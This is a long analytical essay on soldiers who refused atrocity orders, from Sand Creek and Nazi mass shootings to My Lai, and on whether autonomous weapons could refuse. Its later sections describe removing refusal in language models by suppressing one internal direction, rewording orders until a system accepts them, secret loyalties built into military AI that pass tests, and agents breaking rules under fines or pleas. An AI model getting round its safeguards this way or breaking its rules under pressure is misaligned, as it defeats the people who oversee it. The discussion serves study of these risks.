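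In October 1865 the United States signed a treaty with some Cheyenne and Arapaho chiefs that repudiated the "gross and wanton outrages" at Sand Creek and promised compensation for lost property. Some members of the Bent family received land, but the government has never paid many of the other descendants, according to the National Park Service. The inquiries also failed to protect the survivors. War had spread across the plains after the massacre, and on 27 November 1868 cavalry under George Custer attacked another of Black Kettle's villages, killing him, his wife and more than 100 others.

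The letters disappeared, and Colorado's Civil War monument listed Sand Creek as a battle. Copies turned up in a family trunk in 2000, shortly before Congress considered making the site a national memorial. History Colorado describes their influence on the successful campaign for the memorial as overwhelming.

Soule and Cramer achieved much more as witnesses than by holding their fire. Their accounts helped to establish what had happened and to force a governor from office. But the accounts came too late to save the people in the village, and none of the killers was tried for the massacre.

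### How the organisers responded to reluctance

In the German mass shootings, most of the men who found the work unbearable still obeyed, and then drank, broke down or asked for other duties. Their commanders treated this distress as a practical problem and looked for ways to keep the killing going.

Alcohol was the simplest remedy. Russell writes that the unit that carried out some of the first shootings in Lithuania received schnapps after each one. Orders of July 1941 told commanders to look after the shooters, and the commanders arranged social evenings and excursions to help the men forget the day. Alfred Filbert, who led another unit, raised its vodka ration when morale fell.

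Commanders also changed how the men shot. Some had several men fire at each victim so that none of them would feel solely responsible. Others made the victims face away from the shooters, or rotated the squads. Jeckeln divided the work among many men but left the killing itself to a small group of practised shooters. This raised the number of people each shooter could kill, so he needed fewer willing men. On 29 and 30 September 1941, SS and police units using his method shot 33,771 Jews at Babi Yar, a ravine in Kiev.

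The most effective response was to bring in other shooters. On 25 July 1941 Himmler authorised auxiliary police units of Ukrainians, Balts and Belarusians. He gave a shortage of men as his reason, but a member of Einsatzgruppe A testified that the purpose of using locals was "to preserve the psychological equilibrium of our own people." Russell puts the auxiliaries at 33,000 by the end of 1941 and 300,000 by January 1943, though these totals probably include men who did not shoot civilians. In Lithuania, one SS unit reported killing more than 130,000 people in under five months. Eight to ten Germans working with local auxiliaries killed most of them.

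The auxiliaries suffered too. When Jeckeln rotated Latvians with his own shooters in Riga, most of them soon became too drunk to continue. Many auxiliaries elsewhere were former prisoners of war who would otherwise have risked starving in German camps, so they had much more to fear from refusing than a German policeman did.

### Himmler at Minsk and the gas vans

On 15 August 1941 Himmler watched a unit of Einsatzgruppe B shoot about 100 people near Minsk. The sight agitated him, and Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, the regional SS and police commander, said he told Himmler afterwards that the shooters were "finished" for life. Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors* reports Bach-Zelewski's warning that they would become either neurotics or savages. After visiting an asylum on the same trip, Himmler asked Arthur Nebe, who commanded Einsatzgruppe B, to find a different way of killing.

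Beer's *The Development of the Gas-van in the Murdering of the Jews* uses wartime documents and postwar testimony to reconstruct what followed. In September Nebe brought in a chemist from the criminal police laboratory in Berlin. They tried killing psychiatric patients near Minsk with explosives, which did not work as they wanted, and then killed patients at Mogilev with engine exhaust. Nebe's office proposed building vans that used the same method, and the security police ordered them in early October. On about 3 November the SS tested one on around 30 prisoners at the Sachsenhausen concentration camp. The shooting units began using the vans at the end of November or in early December, less than four months after Himmler's visit.

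Men involved in the gas van project later said the reason for it was the strain on the shooters. The mechanic who altered the vans testified that his superior had told him the execution squads were suffering nervous breakdowns. Jeckeln testified that Himmler told him in December 1941 that shooting was too complicated and had a bad effect on the men, and that gas vans would be better.

These witnesses were perpetrators, and it suited them to say that the killing had distressed everyone and that gas was meant to be humane. Bach-Zelewski's warning to Himmler is particularly doubtful because it depends on his own postwar account. But evidence from the time shows that the strain was real. In November 1941 the lawyer Helmuth von Moltke wrote to his wife about a hospital for SS men who had broken down while executing women and children. On 12 December Himmler issued a secret order making senior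 commanders personally responsible for protecting their men from emotional damage, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Bach-Zelewski himself went to hospital, where the chief SS doctor recorded hallucinations connected with the shootings.

Sparing the shooters was only one motive for the gas vans. In 1939 and 1940, before the invasion of the Soviet Union, an SS unit under Herbert Lange had already used bottled gas in a sealed trailer to murder psychiatric patients in occupied Poland and nearby German provinces. The chemist recalled discussing how hard it would be to transport gas bottles to Russia, a reason for using exhaust that was unrelated to the shooters' nerves. Beer thinks the larger vans, which the security police ordered from December 1941, were mainly meant to kill more people at once. Russell adds that shooting required many men and was hard to hide from the public.

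The strain on the shooters best explains why Himmler wanted an alternative in August 1941 and why the first vans went largely to the shooting units. His experts turned to gas because the regime had already been killing psychiatric patients that way in Germany for more than a year. For the same reason, it would probably still have used gas somewhere even if no shooters had been reluctant.

One commander's refusal led directly to the use of gas. In the autumn of 1941 the army asked Walter Stahlecker, the head of Einsatzgruppe A, to shoot the patients of a psychiatric institution. His men had already shot 748 patients elsewhere and found it unusually difficult, so he told Himmler that the army should do its own dirty work. Himmler decided to fly in Lange's unit with its gassing vehicles to kill the patients of three hospitals at Novgorod.

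Shooting remained the most common way of killing Jews in most of the territory that Germany occupied after June 1941, even after the gas vans were introduced, according to Holocaust Denial on Trial. The vans greatly reduced the number of men who had to take part directly, but their crews could still hear the people inside. A German document of June 1942 cited by Beer records that three vans had been used to kill 97,000 people since the previous December.

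The men's distress greatly changed how the organisers killed but had almost no effect on whether they did. It might have had a different effect if more of the men had openly refused, or if their commanders had shared their objections. Because the commanders wanted the killing to continue, they took a shooter's breakdown mainly as a sign that they needed a method he could bear, or another man.

### Refusers as witnesses

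In court, proof that some men had safely refused also weakened the defence of those who had obeyed. Many of the accounts Kitterman collected come from investigations of other people. Griese described his refusal during the case against Bach-Zelewski, and Hornig testified in a trial that grew out of the Ulm case.

Evidence from the men who refused helped to show that defendants who pleaded *Befehlsnotstand* (duress under orders) had not faced the danger they claimed. It was much less useful against defendants who said they had honestly but mistakenly feared that danger, as the men accused of crimes at Belzec did, because they might never have heard of the refusals.

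Defendants found it harder to explain away refusals that had happened close to them. The Darmstadt court could compare Nöll's conduct with Sibille's, and the Israeli court could compare Dahan's with that of the officers who had spared people. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had heard Trapp's offer themselves, and Browning argues that the battalion's history disproves some of the supposed causes of mass killing, including coercion.

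It usually made no difference to the victims whether a man refused openly or hid behind a truck, but it could matter a great deal in court. Unlike a man who hid, one who said no to an officer and went unpunished had shown that refusing was possible, often in front of men who later claimed that they'd had no choice.

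## What would be lost if the soldier were a machine

The German organisers of mass shootings never found a way to kill without people, and even the gas vans needed crews. An autonomous weapon would replace the man who fires. A typical one is a drone that circles over an area until its software recognises a target, then launches a missile at it. People design the drone and decide where to send it, but nobody decides on the particular shot. Trabucco and Heller wrote in *Beyond the Ban* (2022) that Russia and Ukraine had already used drones with autonomous targeting functions, though perhaps always with a person supervising.

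Many opponents of these weapons argue that if machines did the shooting, nobody would be left to refuse. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Some soldiers refuse orders to kill civilians.
2. Refusal sometimes limits an atrocity or makes it costlier to order.
3. An autonomous weapon does not refuse.
4. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons therefore removes a check on atrocities.

In a passage that Heller (2023) quotes, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wrote that a weapon that cannot make moral judgments cannot resist an immoral order as a human soldier might. Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on such weapons in its report *Losing Humanity*, arguing that they would lack the human qualities, above all compassion, that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians". This argument covers more than refusal, because compassion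 can also stop a soldier from killing on his own initiative.

### The premises and the historical record

Some soldiers do refuse, but they are a minority. In Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101, at least four in five of the men assigned to shoot did so, although their commander had offered to excuse them. Heller cites a list of 20 places where more than 1,000 civilians a year are being killed on purpose, and infers that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. The inference is loose, because a count of killings leaves out any massacre that failed for lack of willing men. But the German evidence also suggests that most soldiers obey, so the case for human soldiers can't rest on what the typical soldier does.

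There is less evidence that refusal limits atrocities. Other soldiers usually did the killing instead, and the clearest exceptions, at Kafr Bara and in Josef Sibille's company, involved officers who controlled all the men available. There is better evidence that reluctance makes killing harder to carry out. German commanders had to change their methods and recruit auxiliaries to keep the killing going. A state bent on genocide could do this. A major with one battalion and no such backing might not be able to, but his case would leave few records because he would probably never give the order.

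Soldiers who dislike what they have seen also talk about it. Ronald Ridenhour learned of My Lai from men in Charlie Company, and the letters of Silas Soule and Joseph Cramer helped bring about the inquiries into Sand Creek. Machines would not confide in friends or write such letters. They would also have no comrade like Hugh Thompson, who could argue with a lieutenant face to face and count on American soldiers not to fire on him.

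The Nazi gas vans are the nearest historical parallel to replacing the shooter with a machine. The parallel is imperfect because people still chose the victims and loaded the vans. But the regime did respond to reluctance to shoot by reducing the number of people whose cooperation it needed.

The number of people who must be willing to kill matters more than whether the weapon is fully autonomous. Shooting 1,500 people, as at Józefów, takes 150 willing men if each kills ten. If one operator's drones can kill 100 people, the officer in charge needs 15 operators, and 485 of 500 men could refuse without saving anyone. If the drones can kill all 1,500, he needs one operator, or none if he launches them himself. A remotely piloted weapon that let one person kill as many people as a group of soldiers could would also weaken the check that refusal provides, though its pilot could still refuse.

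Whether an autonomous weapon would ever refuse an order depends on its design. Grimal and Pollard think a future machine might be able to reject an order that appeared manifestly unlawful. The argument that replacing soldiers with machines would remove the chance of refusal applies only to weapons that lack this ability or whose owners can switch it off.

Some people would still be involved. Programmers would write the software, technicians would arm and launch the drones, and any of them could refuse. A skilled programmer may even be harder to replace than a rifleman, but once the software exists, his employer can copy it without him, so it is too late for him to refuse. The technicians would be further from the killing than the soldiers who guarded the square at Krucha, and they might not know who the targets were. In Milgram's obedience experiments, nearly all the volunteers stayed to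 the end when somebody else pressed the switches.

### The freedom not to shoot

Some critics defend the soldier's ability to hold his fire even when firing would be legal. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called these situations "It's lawful, but it's awful" moments. Heyns (2017) argued that something may hold a person back in such a moment. A weapon set to use all the force the law allows would kill people whom a soldier might have spared.

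The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus bases a similar argument on agency, the capacity to choose one's own acts. Leveringhaus (2022) surveys three objections to autonomous weapons, which are that nobody would be responsible for what they did, that they violate human dignity, and that they replace human agency with an artificial kind. He developed the last objection in a 2018 article. He argues that a soldier with an enemy in his sights can always choose not to shoot, even if only out of pity, while a robot programmed to attack that enemy cannot. Leveringhaus is defending the soldier's power to choose and does not think soldiers should always show mercy. He suggests, for example, that it might be wrong to show mercy to a genocidal militia on its way to a massacre.

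In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend the same freedom, even on the assumption that machines could follow the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better. They argue that the law permits a soldier to attack a legitimate target but never obliges him to, so every lawful attack involves a person's choice. If machines attacked every target the law allowed, force would no longer be used selectively, and even a perfectly legal war could become much bloodier.

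Shany and Shereshevsky also appeal to dignity. They argue that people need to believe their lives are not scripted in advance, and that on a battlefield this belief depends on someone who might still change his mind. He might do so for any reason, even a whim. This lets them avoid the usual objection that soldiers bring cruelty as well as compassion. Their example is George Orwell, who did not fire at an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers.

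Shany and Shereshevsky accept that if machines dramatically reduced death and suffering, that could outweigh the value of choice. They add that engineers might one day build weapons that hold back as people sometimes do, which would weaken the argument, though they see little sign that states are planning any.

Orwell's man was a lawful target, and so are most of the people this argument would protect. The soldiers who refused at Krugloye and Kafr Bara did not need the freedom to show more mercy than the law requires, because the law already forbade killing those villagers. Shany and Shereshevsky assume that machines obey the law, which sets aside the case in which a commander uses a machine to commit a crime. The history of soldiers refusing criminal orders therefore adds little to their argument, which would stand without it.

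Heller objects to treating mercy towards enemy soldiers as an obvious good. He discusses a story from Anzio, in Italy, where British soldiers in the Second World War saw a German enjoying the spring day in full view of them and scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant thought this a mistake, since the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the man might have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, which is a bad result if it is resisting an aggressor. The objection is serious, but it doesn't apply to a refusal to shoot villagers, whom the law protects whether or not sparing them is convenient.

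### Soldiers ordered against their own people

A newer version of the argument concerns who would control an army of machines. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a state by force has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader took over the work of soldiers and officials, he would no longer need that cooperation. The report also warns that someone could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Its proposed remedies include auditing systems for such loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single person controls them all.

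Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons to defend themselves, but fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation and turn it on their own population. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat the following month, he argued that constitutional protections rely on people in the armed forces who would disobey an illegal order. That month his company refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In public, he stressed a narrower reason, that current models were too unreliable.

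Most of the soldiers and policemen in the cases from Germany, Vietnam and Bosnia were sent against foreigners or people their own side treated as enemies. A conscript ordered to fire on a crowd in his own capital may share its language and politics and have relatives in it. That probably makes him more likely to refuse, but he may still obey. At Kafr Qasim, Gabriel Dahan's men shot citizens of the state they served, and some of the policemen did not see the victims as fellow citizens.

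Refusal may also achieve more in a coup than in a massacre, where the officer in charge can usually find other soldiers willing to shoot. People plotting a coup are often unsure of their forces, and a few units that stay in barracks can decide whether it succeeds. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take power and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's special forces and several army commanders balked, and the coup collapsed within three days.

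But governments can also replace soldiers who refuse to act against their own country's citizens. When the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead it into the city. He went to prison for five years. His army went in under other officers, and the troops killed hundreds of people at least.

The argument about coups is therefore stronger than the one about massacres in one respect, because refusal has the best chance of deciding the outcome in a coup. It is also more speculative, because a leader could do without soldiers only if drones controlled by very few people replaced most of the country's troops. The evidence on German policemen in occupied Poland can show how organisers dealt with reluctance, but it is a poor guide to how an army would behave in its own capital.

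### Rage, fear and error

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines could behave better than soldiers in war, for reasons that Trabucco and Heller summarise. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, where a frightened soldier may shoot first. It doesn't hate, tire or panic. It doesn't ignore new information, as a soldier expecting an enemy might. Its sensors could be better than human eyes, and it could combine information from more sources, faster than a person can. Placed among soldiers, it could also report their crimes without fear or bias. Given what he calls soldiers' "dismal record", Arkin argues that using such weapons could become a moral requirement.

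Some atrocities fit his argument well. Nobody ordered the murders near Mahmudiyah, and no machine would have had the motives of the men who committed them. At My Lai, anger at Charlie Company's recent losses may have made the men more ready to shoot. Other cases fit it badly. Most of the men at Krucha were unwilling and killed because their sergeant told them to. At Józefów, pity and disgust made men drop out, and a machine without hatred would lack those feelings too. Heyns, as Heller quotes him, agreed that autonomous weapons would not act out of revenge or panic, and would not torture civilians "unless specifically programmed to do so". An order to commit an atrocity could take the form of such programming.

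Arkin's point about reporting is attractive because soldiers so often kept quiet, as the two Army journalists at My Lai did. Heller adds that anyone who used a machine to commit a war crime would probably leave a trace of the order in its system. At Krucha, by comparison, the court had to rely on men's memories for much of what happened. But a recording helps only if it reaches somebody who wants to act on it. The officers who covered up My Lai would have received the machine's data first, whereas Ridenhour could write to the president without asking them.

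Trabucco and Heller are more concerned with honest mistakes. They report that in the Gulf War of 1991, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles the Americans lost. Soldiers who mistake their own side's tanks for the enemy's will also mistake civilians for fighters. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make such mistakes more likely. So does holding a gun, because psychologists have found in experiments that people holding one are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

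Trabucco and Heller propose to settle the matter by comparing soldiers and machines task by task. In one example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. To spare them, a soldier or a machine must recognise ordinary clothes, see no sign of membership in an armed group, tell grass-cutting from digging a trench, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Trabucco and Heller do not claim to know which would do better, because nobody has done the research. They think machines might eventually outperform soldiers in some situations, and that a ban on the machines would then mean preferring more deaths to fewer "simply because humans are doing the killing".

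A soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter has no reason to refuse to shoot. Heller cites an estimate by the lawyer Gregory McNeal that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. If that is roughly right, better target recognition might save many more lives in such wars than compassion could. But misidentification caused almost none of the deaths in the shootings at Babi Yar or Józefów. Sparing those victims would have required a commander who did not want them dead, or men who refused to shoot them.

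### The dispute between Heller and his critics

Heller mainly criticizes opponents of autonomous weapons for comparing them with an ideal soldier, one who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Psychological research suggests that nobody is like that in combat. Heller concludes that machines will in time follow the law better than soldiers "ever have or ever will".

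He also answers the objection that people will still program and launch the weapons, and will bring their flaws with them. He argues that they will make their decisions before the battle, in "cooler moments", with time to think and to check one another. This is persuasive about panic and exhaustion, but not about killings done under orders. Neither Major Commichau in Belarus nor Major Malinki in Israel gave his order in the middle of a battle. Men who plan an atrocity at a desk may be calm, and in these cases the objections came from officers and men lower in the chain of command.

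Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reject the charge that critics idealise soldiers. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they write that they know of no critic who assumes soldiers are good, or even mostly good. They argue that killing has a meaning only people can understand, and that the laws of war were written for fallible human beings who can take responsibility for it. In their view, Heller is the one who idealises, because he compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. They note that he supports his optimism about recognising weapons with a figure of nearly 95% from a company's promotional video for a product meant to detect concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

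Shany and Shereshevsky want to judge the weapons by what the technology does now. Their example is Project Maven, an American system that uses AI to suggest targets. A person still approves each target, but they cite Bloomberg reporting that a user could approve as many as 80 in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They think this person keeps the freedom that matters to them, since he can still say no. But that freedom is a much weaker check on atrocities. Sibille had a night to think about his order, and the men who dropped out at Józefów could see whom they were killing. Someone with 45 seconds and a mark on a screen may never learn that there is a reason to refuse.

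In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the last piece in the exchange, Heller concedes that company claims deserve suspicion and that his prediction may be wrong. He proposes only a comparative standard, under which an army may use an autonomous weapon in a situation if the weapon follows the law there at least as well as soldiers would, and the state must prove that it does. He says he will join the campaign against the machines if they never meet that test. He thinks his critics should make a similar commitment, and asks what moral objection could remain if the unpredictable errors of machines killed fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers. He grants that machines have biases but argues that engineers can train them far more than any human recruit, and that nobody can train soldiers under a realistic fear of death.

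Heller also disputes how much understanding the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argued that telling a fighter from a civilian can depend on reading a person's intentions from tone of voice, expression and posture, which a machine could not do reliably. Heller replies that the law relies mostly on visible signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag, because soldiers are bad at judging intentions. He accepts that some cases will need human judgment.

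Heller is right that his critics should say what evidence would change their minds, and Schwarz and Renic do not give a clear answer. But the test he proposes measures only how a weapon behaves when its operators are trying to obey the law. A drone that never mistakes a farmer for a fighter would pass, and its owner could then order it to kill farmers. Heller answers this in his 2023 article by suggesting that engineers might program the weapon so that no commander could make it attack people it had identified as civilians. If they can, his position is much stronger. Until they do, passing the test is little evidence that a weapon could not be ordered to kill civilians.

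His standard also assumes that armies will use each weapon only in situations where it has proved itself. *Making the Case* gives a reason to doubt this. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated target in a desert, but armies then used them widely in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

### Killing on impulse and killing on orders

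Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different killings in mind. Soldiers commit some on their own initiative and others under orders. Either kind could involve people or machines.

| | Soldiers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Killing begun on the spot** | Rage, revenge, cruelty and fear, as at Mahmudiyah. Comrades can intervene or report it. | No rage or revenge, but errors and malfunctions, possibly on a large scale. |
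| **Killing ordered from above** | Most obey and others usually replace those who refuse. Now and then a commander keeps his men out, as at Kafr Bara. | The weapon carries out the order unless its design prevents it. |

Arkin relies on the top row of the table, where there is no criminal order, because replacing soldiers removes most of the motives for murder. Trabucco and Heller rely on it too, because soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake. Schwarz and Renic reply mainly that machines would make far more errors than Heller expects. Purves and his colleagues, Amodei and the Forethought report rely on the bottom row, where the danger is a commander who no longer has to persuade anyone to carry out a criminal order. Heller's best reply to them is that soldiers usually obey such orders. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument does not fit in the table because it concerns legal killings.

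A complete comparison would have to weigh the civilians machines would save against the additional civilians who would be killed on orders. Suppose that soldiers kill *A* civilians a year through their own crimes and mistakes, and that machines would reduce this by a share *s*. Suppose also that *B* civilians die each year on orders, and that commanders who no longer had to worry about refusal would increase this by a share *g*. Machines would save lives overall only if *s* × *A* were greater than *g* × *B*. With invented figures of 1,000 for *A* and one half for *s*, machines would save 500 people a year. A 50% rise in ordered killing would cancel that gain if *B* were also 1,000, but a 5% rise would be enough if *B* were 10,000.

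Psychologists and engineers can try to estimate *s* by the method Trabucco and Heller propose, but nobody has a good estimate of *g*. It may have been small for a regime like Himmler's, since he found the men he needed anyway. It would be larger for a commander who holds back because he is unsure of his troops, or for a politician who wants to stay in power after losing an election. Ordered killing is also uneven. Most armies may order no massacre in most years, whereas the SS and police killed tens of thousands of people at Babi Yar in two days. An army could therefore use autonomous weapons for decades with fewer civilian deaths than before, and its citizens could learn almost nothing from that record about what the weapons would do under a government that wanted to kill them.

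## Whether refusal can be built into machines

Heller suggests designing autonomous weapons so that a commander can't turn them on civilians. Such a weapon would have built-in refusal, meaning that it could reject an instruction that breaks a rule its makers have given it. Simple versions already exist. Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, gives the example of a chatbot that will not explain how to make mustard gas. Refusal is harder to build into a weapon, because whether an attack is a crime usually depends on who is being attacked.

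### How a machine would refuse

Suppose an officer orders an armed drone to attack a group of people on a road. A drone with built-in refusal would handle the order in stages:

1. It receives the order and reads from it the target, the place and the weapon.
2. It gathers evidence about the target from its cameras, earlier flights, maps and any target lists the army has loaded.
3. It applies its rules to that evidence, for example a rule against attacking people who have surrendered.
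4. It attacks, declines, or asks a human.

Engineers can easily write a rule against attacking civilians, but a drone must then identify who is a civilian, which is harder. Having it refer the decision to a human helps only if that person did not give the order. Lieutenant Calley, who ordered the killings at the ditch at My Lai, would have told a machine there to fire.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin developed an early, detailed design in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that chooses an action and the weapon, and it holds two kinds of rules. Prohibitions forbid certain attacks, such as one on a protected building. Obligations come from the mission's orders and require certain attacks. The weapon may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition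 and at least one obligation calls for it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a combination of weapon and firing position that keeps the harm within a limit. If no combination does, it blocks the attack.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, tested the design in a simulation. A drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and held its fire because the rules protected the site. The simulation supplied the fighters' identity, so the test could not show whether a real drone would have identified them. Arkin also let a human operator overrule a refusal, but only if the operator accepted responsibility. That requirement might make a careless officer reconsider, but it would not have stopped Major Commichau in Belarus, who signed a written order to kill the Jews when Captain Nöll asked for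 one.

Grimal and Pollard would give machines wider grounds for refusing. They propose "robot rules of engagement" for a future system capable enough to count, on the face of it, as conscious. Several independent subsystems would each judge one question. The machine would keep verifying the target and weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. It would also look for signs that the person giving the order was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. If it found any, it should reject the order even if the order complied with the law of war. The hardest case they work through is a machine that refuses to launch a nuclear weapon. They argue that commanders will be obliged to use such machines and respect their refusals, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires precautions before an attack.

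The check on motives is the weakest part of the proposal. A soldier may lawfully attack an enemy he hates, and a machine that vetoed lawful orders because of the commander's motives would be making his military decisions for him. The check would also miss some crimes, since Commichau seems to have given his order quite calmly. Grimal and Pollard compare the machine to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which pushes the nose down when a pilot climbs too steeply. They concede in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max in 2019. The software relied on a single faulty sensor and overrode pilots who were right, and two crashes killed 346 people.

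*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and a colleague, proposes a third approach. It deals with AI agents that could do computer-based work as well as human experts, and it focuses more on government offices than on drones. It argues that an agent should be loyal to the person or institution it works for but should refuse to break the law for them. Earlier writers on the subject expected engineers to translate each law into code, as Arkin did with his prohibitions. O'Keefe and his colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. They would place legal duties directly on the agents, starting with the core of constitutional and criminal law.

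Arkin's rules have one advantage over a system that reasons about the law in words, because an engineer can inspect them and the same facts always produce the same result. A system that reasons in words can cover situations its designers never thought of, but a clever officer can also try to argue it out of refusing.

### Is a person whom a machine blocks obeying the law?

Holland Michel doubts that a weapon that can refuse illegal orders would make its users law-abiding. He grants that many people want such weapons, and that Amnesty International objects to present ones partly because they can't refuse. But he argues that a commander follows the law by choosing to follow it. If a commander orders a strike on civilians and the weapon refuses, the civilians are safe, but the commander has neither complied with the law nor quite broken it. Holland Michel calls this outcome "some third thing"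 and thinks it would become more common as weapons improve, because the more closely a machine enforces the law, the less room its user has to comply with it.

The objection has little force against a commander who wants to commit a crime. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who takes a substantial step towards a war crime is guilty of an attempt if circumstances independent of his intentions prevent it. A machine's refusal would be such a circumstance. Human refusers put commanders in the same position. When Josef Sibille refused to have the Jews in his area shot, Major Commichau failed to get that part of his order carried out, but nobody would say that Sibille had damaged the major's capacity to obey the law. The one real difference is that Sibille complied with the law by refusing, whereas nobody would have done so if a machine had refused. This matters morally, but the intended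 victims would have been just as safe.

Holland Michel's argument is stronger for a well-meaning officer who stops checking targets. If his weapon has rejected every unlawful target for a year, he may begin to approve targets without looking at them, assuming the machine will catch any that are unlawful. Under the law of war, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. An officer who leaves this to the weapon has not met that duty, even if every strike turns out to be lawful. This is a good reason to make the officer decide first and to keep the machine's refusal as a backstop he can't count on, but not a reason to build a weapon that will attack whatever he points it at.

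### Programmed and human refusal

Soldiers have refused orders for personal reasons that their armies did not plan for. Lieutenant Hornig drew on his legal training and his faith, and Binyamin Kol on his memory of a policeman in Germany in 1938. Engineers and the army that pays them decide what a machine will refuse. They could make refusal more reliable than most armies have with their recruits, since every copy would have the rule against shooting prisoners and none would be too tired or frightened to apply it. But the army may want the crime committed. If German engineers had built such machines for the invasion of the Soviet Union, they would presumably have programmed them to shoot captured commissars.

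Whoever controls a machine's software can also remove its ability to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that refusal in each of 13 openly available chat models depended on a single pattern of internal activity. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept most of their other abilities. Officers of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could leave unwilling men out of a firing squad, but they could not remove the men's ability to refuse in this way. An army could give an outside body, such as a court or an allied state, the power to change a weapon's rules, but few governments would accept this in wartime.

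Commanders deceive soldiers about who is a civilian, and they could deceive machines too. On the eve of My Lai, Barker's staff said that most civilians would have left for market by seven. The men then saw women and children in front of them, and a handful refused to kill them. A drone that took its targets from a list would have no second source of information, and an officer who wanted the villagers dead could enter them as fighters. A drone that put more weight on its own cameras would be harder to fool. Small children, raised hands and people sitting under guard are all visible from the air, and most of the victims in the massacres this report describes were visibly harmless. But the enemy could exploit a drone that held its fire on such people, for instance by moving fighters among children.

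A machine's record of a criminal order would go first to the army that gave the order. For the record to serve as evidence, engineers would have to design the machine to send it outside the chain of command, and a government would have to allow that design.

### One hundred soldiers and one hundred copies

If an officer orders 100 soldiers to shoot and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9^100, or about 99.997%. If the officer instead has 100 drones running one system, and that system has a 10% chance of refusing as a whole, the chance that at least one drone refuses is 10%. The average number of refusals is ten in both cases.

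The identical drones have an advantage over independent soldiers, because in the other 10% of cases all 100 drones refuse and the killing stops. Independent soldiers would hardly ever save the victims. The chance that even half of them refuse is far below one in a billion, and the officer can usually finish with the men who are left. But at least one soldier will almost certainly refuse and may later be a witness, while the drones usually produce no refuser.

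Real soldiers do not refuse independently either. At Józefów one man stepped forward, and another ten or twelve followed once they saw Major Trapp protect him. At Krucha nobody volunteered to shoot, but nearly everyone then did as Sergeant Zimber told them. Suppose the mood in half of all units is such that nobody refuses, while each man in the other half has a 20% chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 10%, but the chance that a unit has at least one refuser falls from 99.997% to about 50%. Human units therefore lie between the two extremes. But moods differ between units, so Lieutenant Lampert could hold his fire at Kafr Bara while Lieutenant Dahan's men were shooting at Kafr Qasim. An army that ran one system everywhere would lose that variety, and a single update could change the behaviour of all its drones overnight.

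An officer can also keep rewording a criminal order until the system accepts it. If the system rejects nine out of ten wordings and each attempt is independent, he has a better than 99% chance of getting one through in 44 attempts. Attempts on the same system are not really independent, and a good system would take the earlier ones into account. But he could rehearse on a private copy, where no one would see the failed attempts.

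### How language models respond to rules and pressure

No public test has measured how often an autonomous weapon refuses a criminal order. Researchers have tested language models, the technology O'Keefe and his co-authors rely on, and the results suggest that putting a rule in a system's instructions does not ensure that the system follows it.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models each act as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant's instructions included a state environmental rule that large purchases must come from certified suppliers, and also told it to keep costs down. It had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The certified suppliers charged $5,200 or more, and the others $3,100 or less. When the rule was phrased as a plain command with no mention of penalties, ten of the twelve models followed it every time.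 Across all conditions, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

Telling a model about a small and unlikely fine often made matters worse. With the rule still phrased as a command, compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Managers who authorised an exception and employees who pleaded a deadline also each caused large failures in all twelve models. Neither standard benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would hold out.

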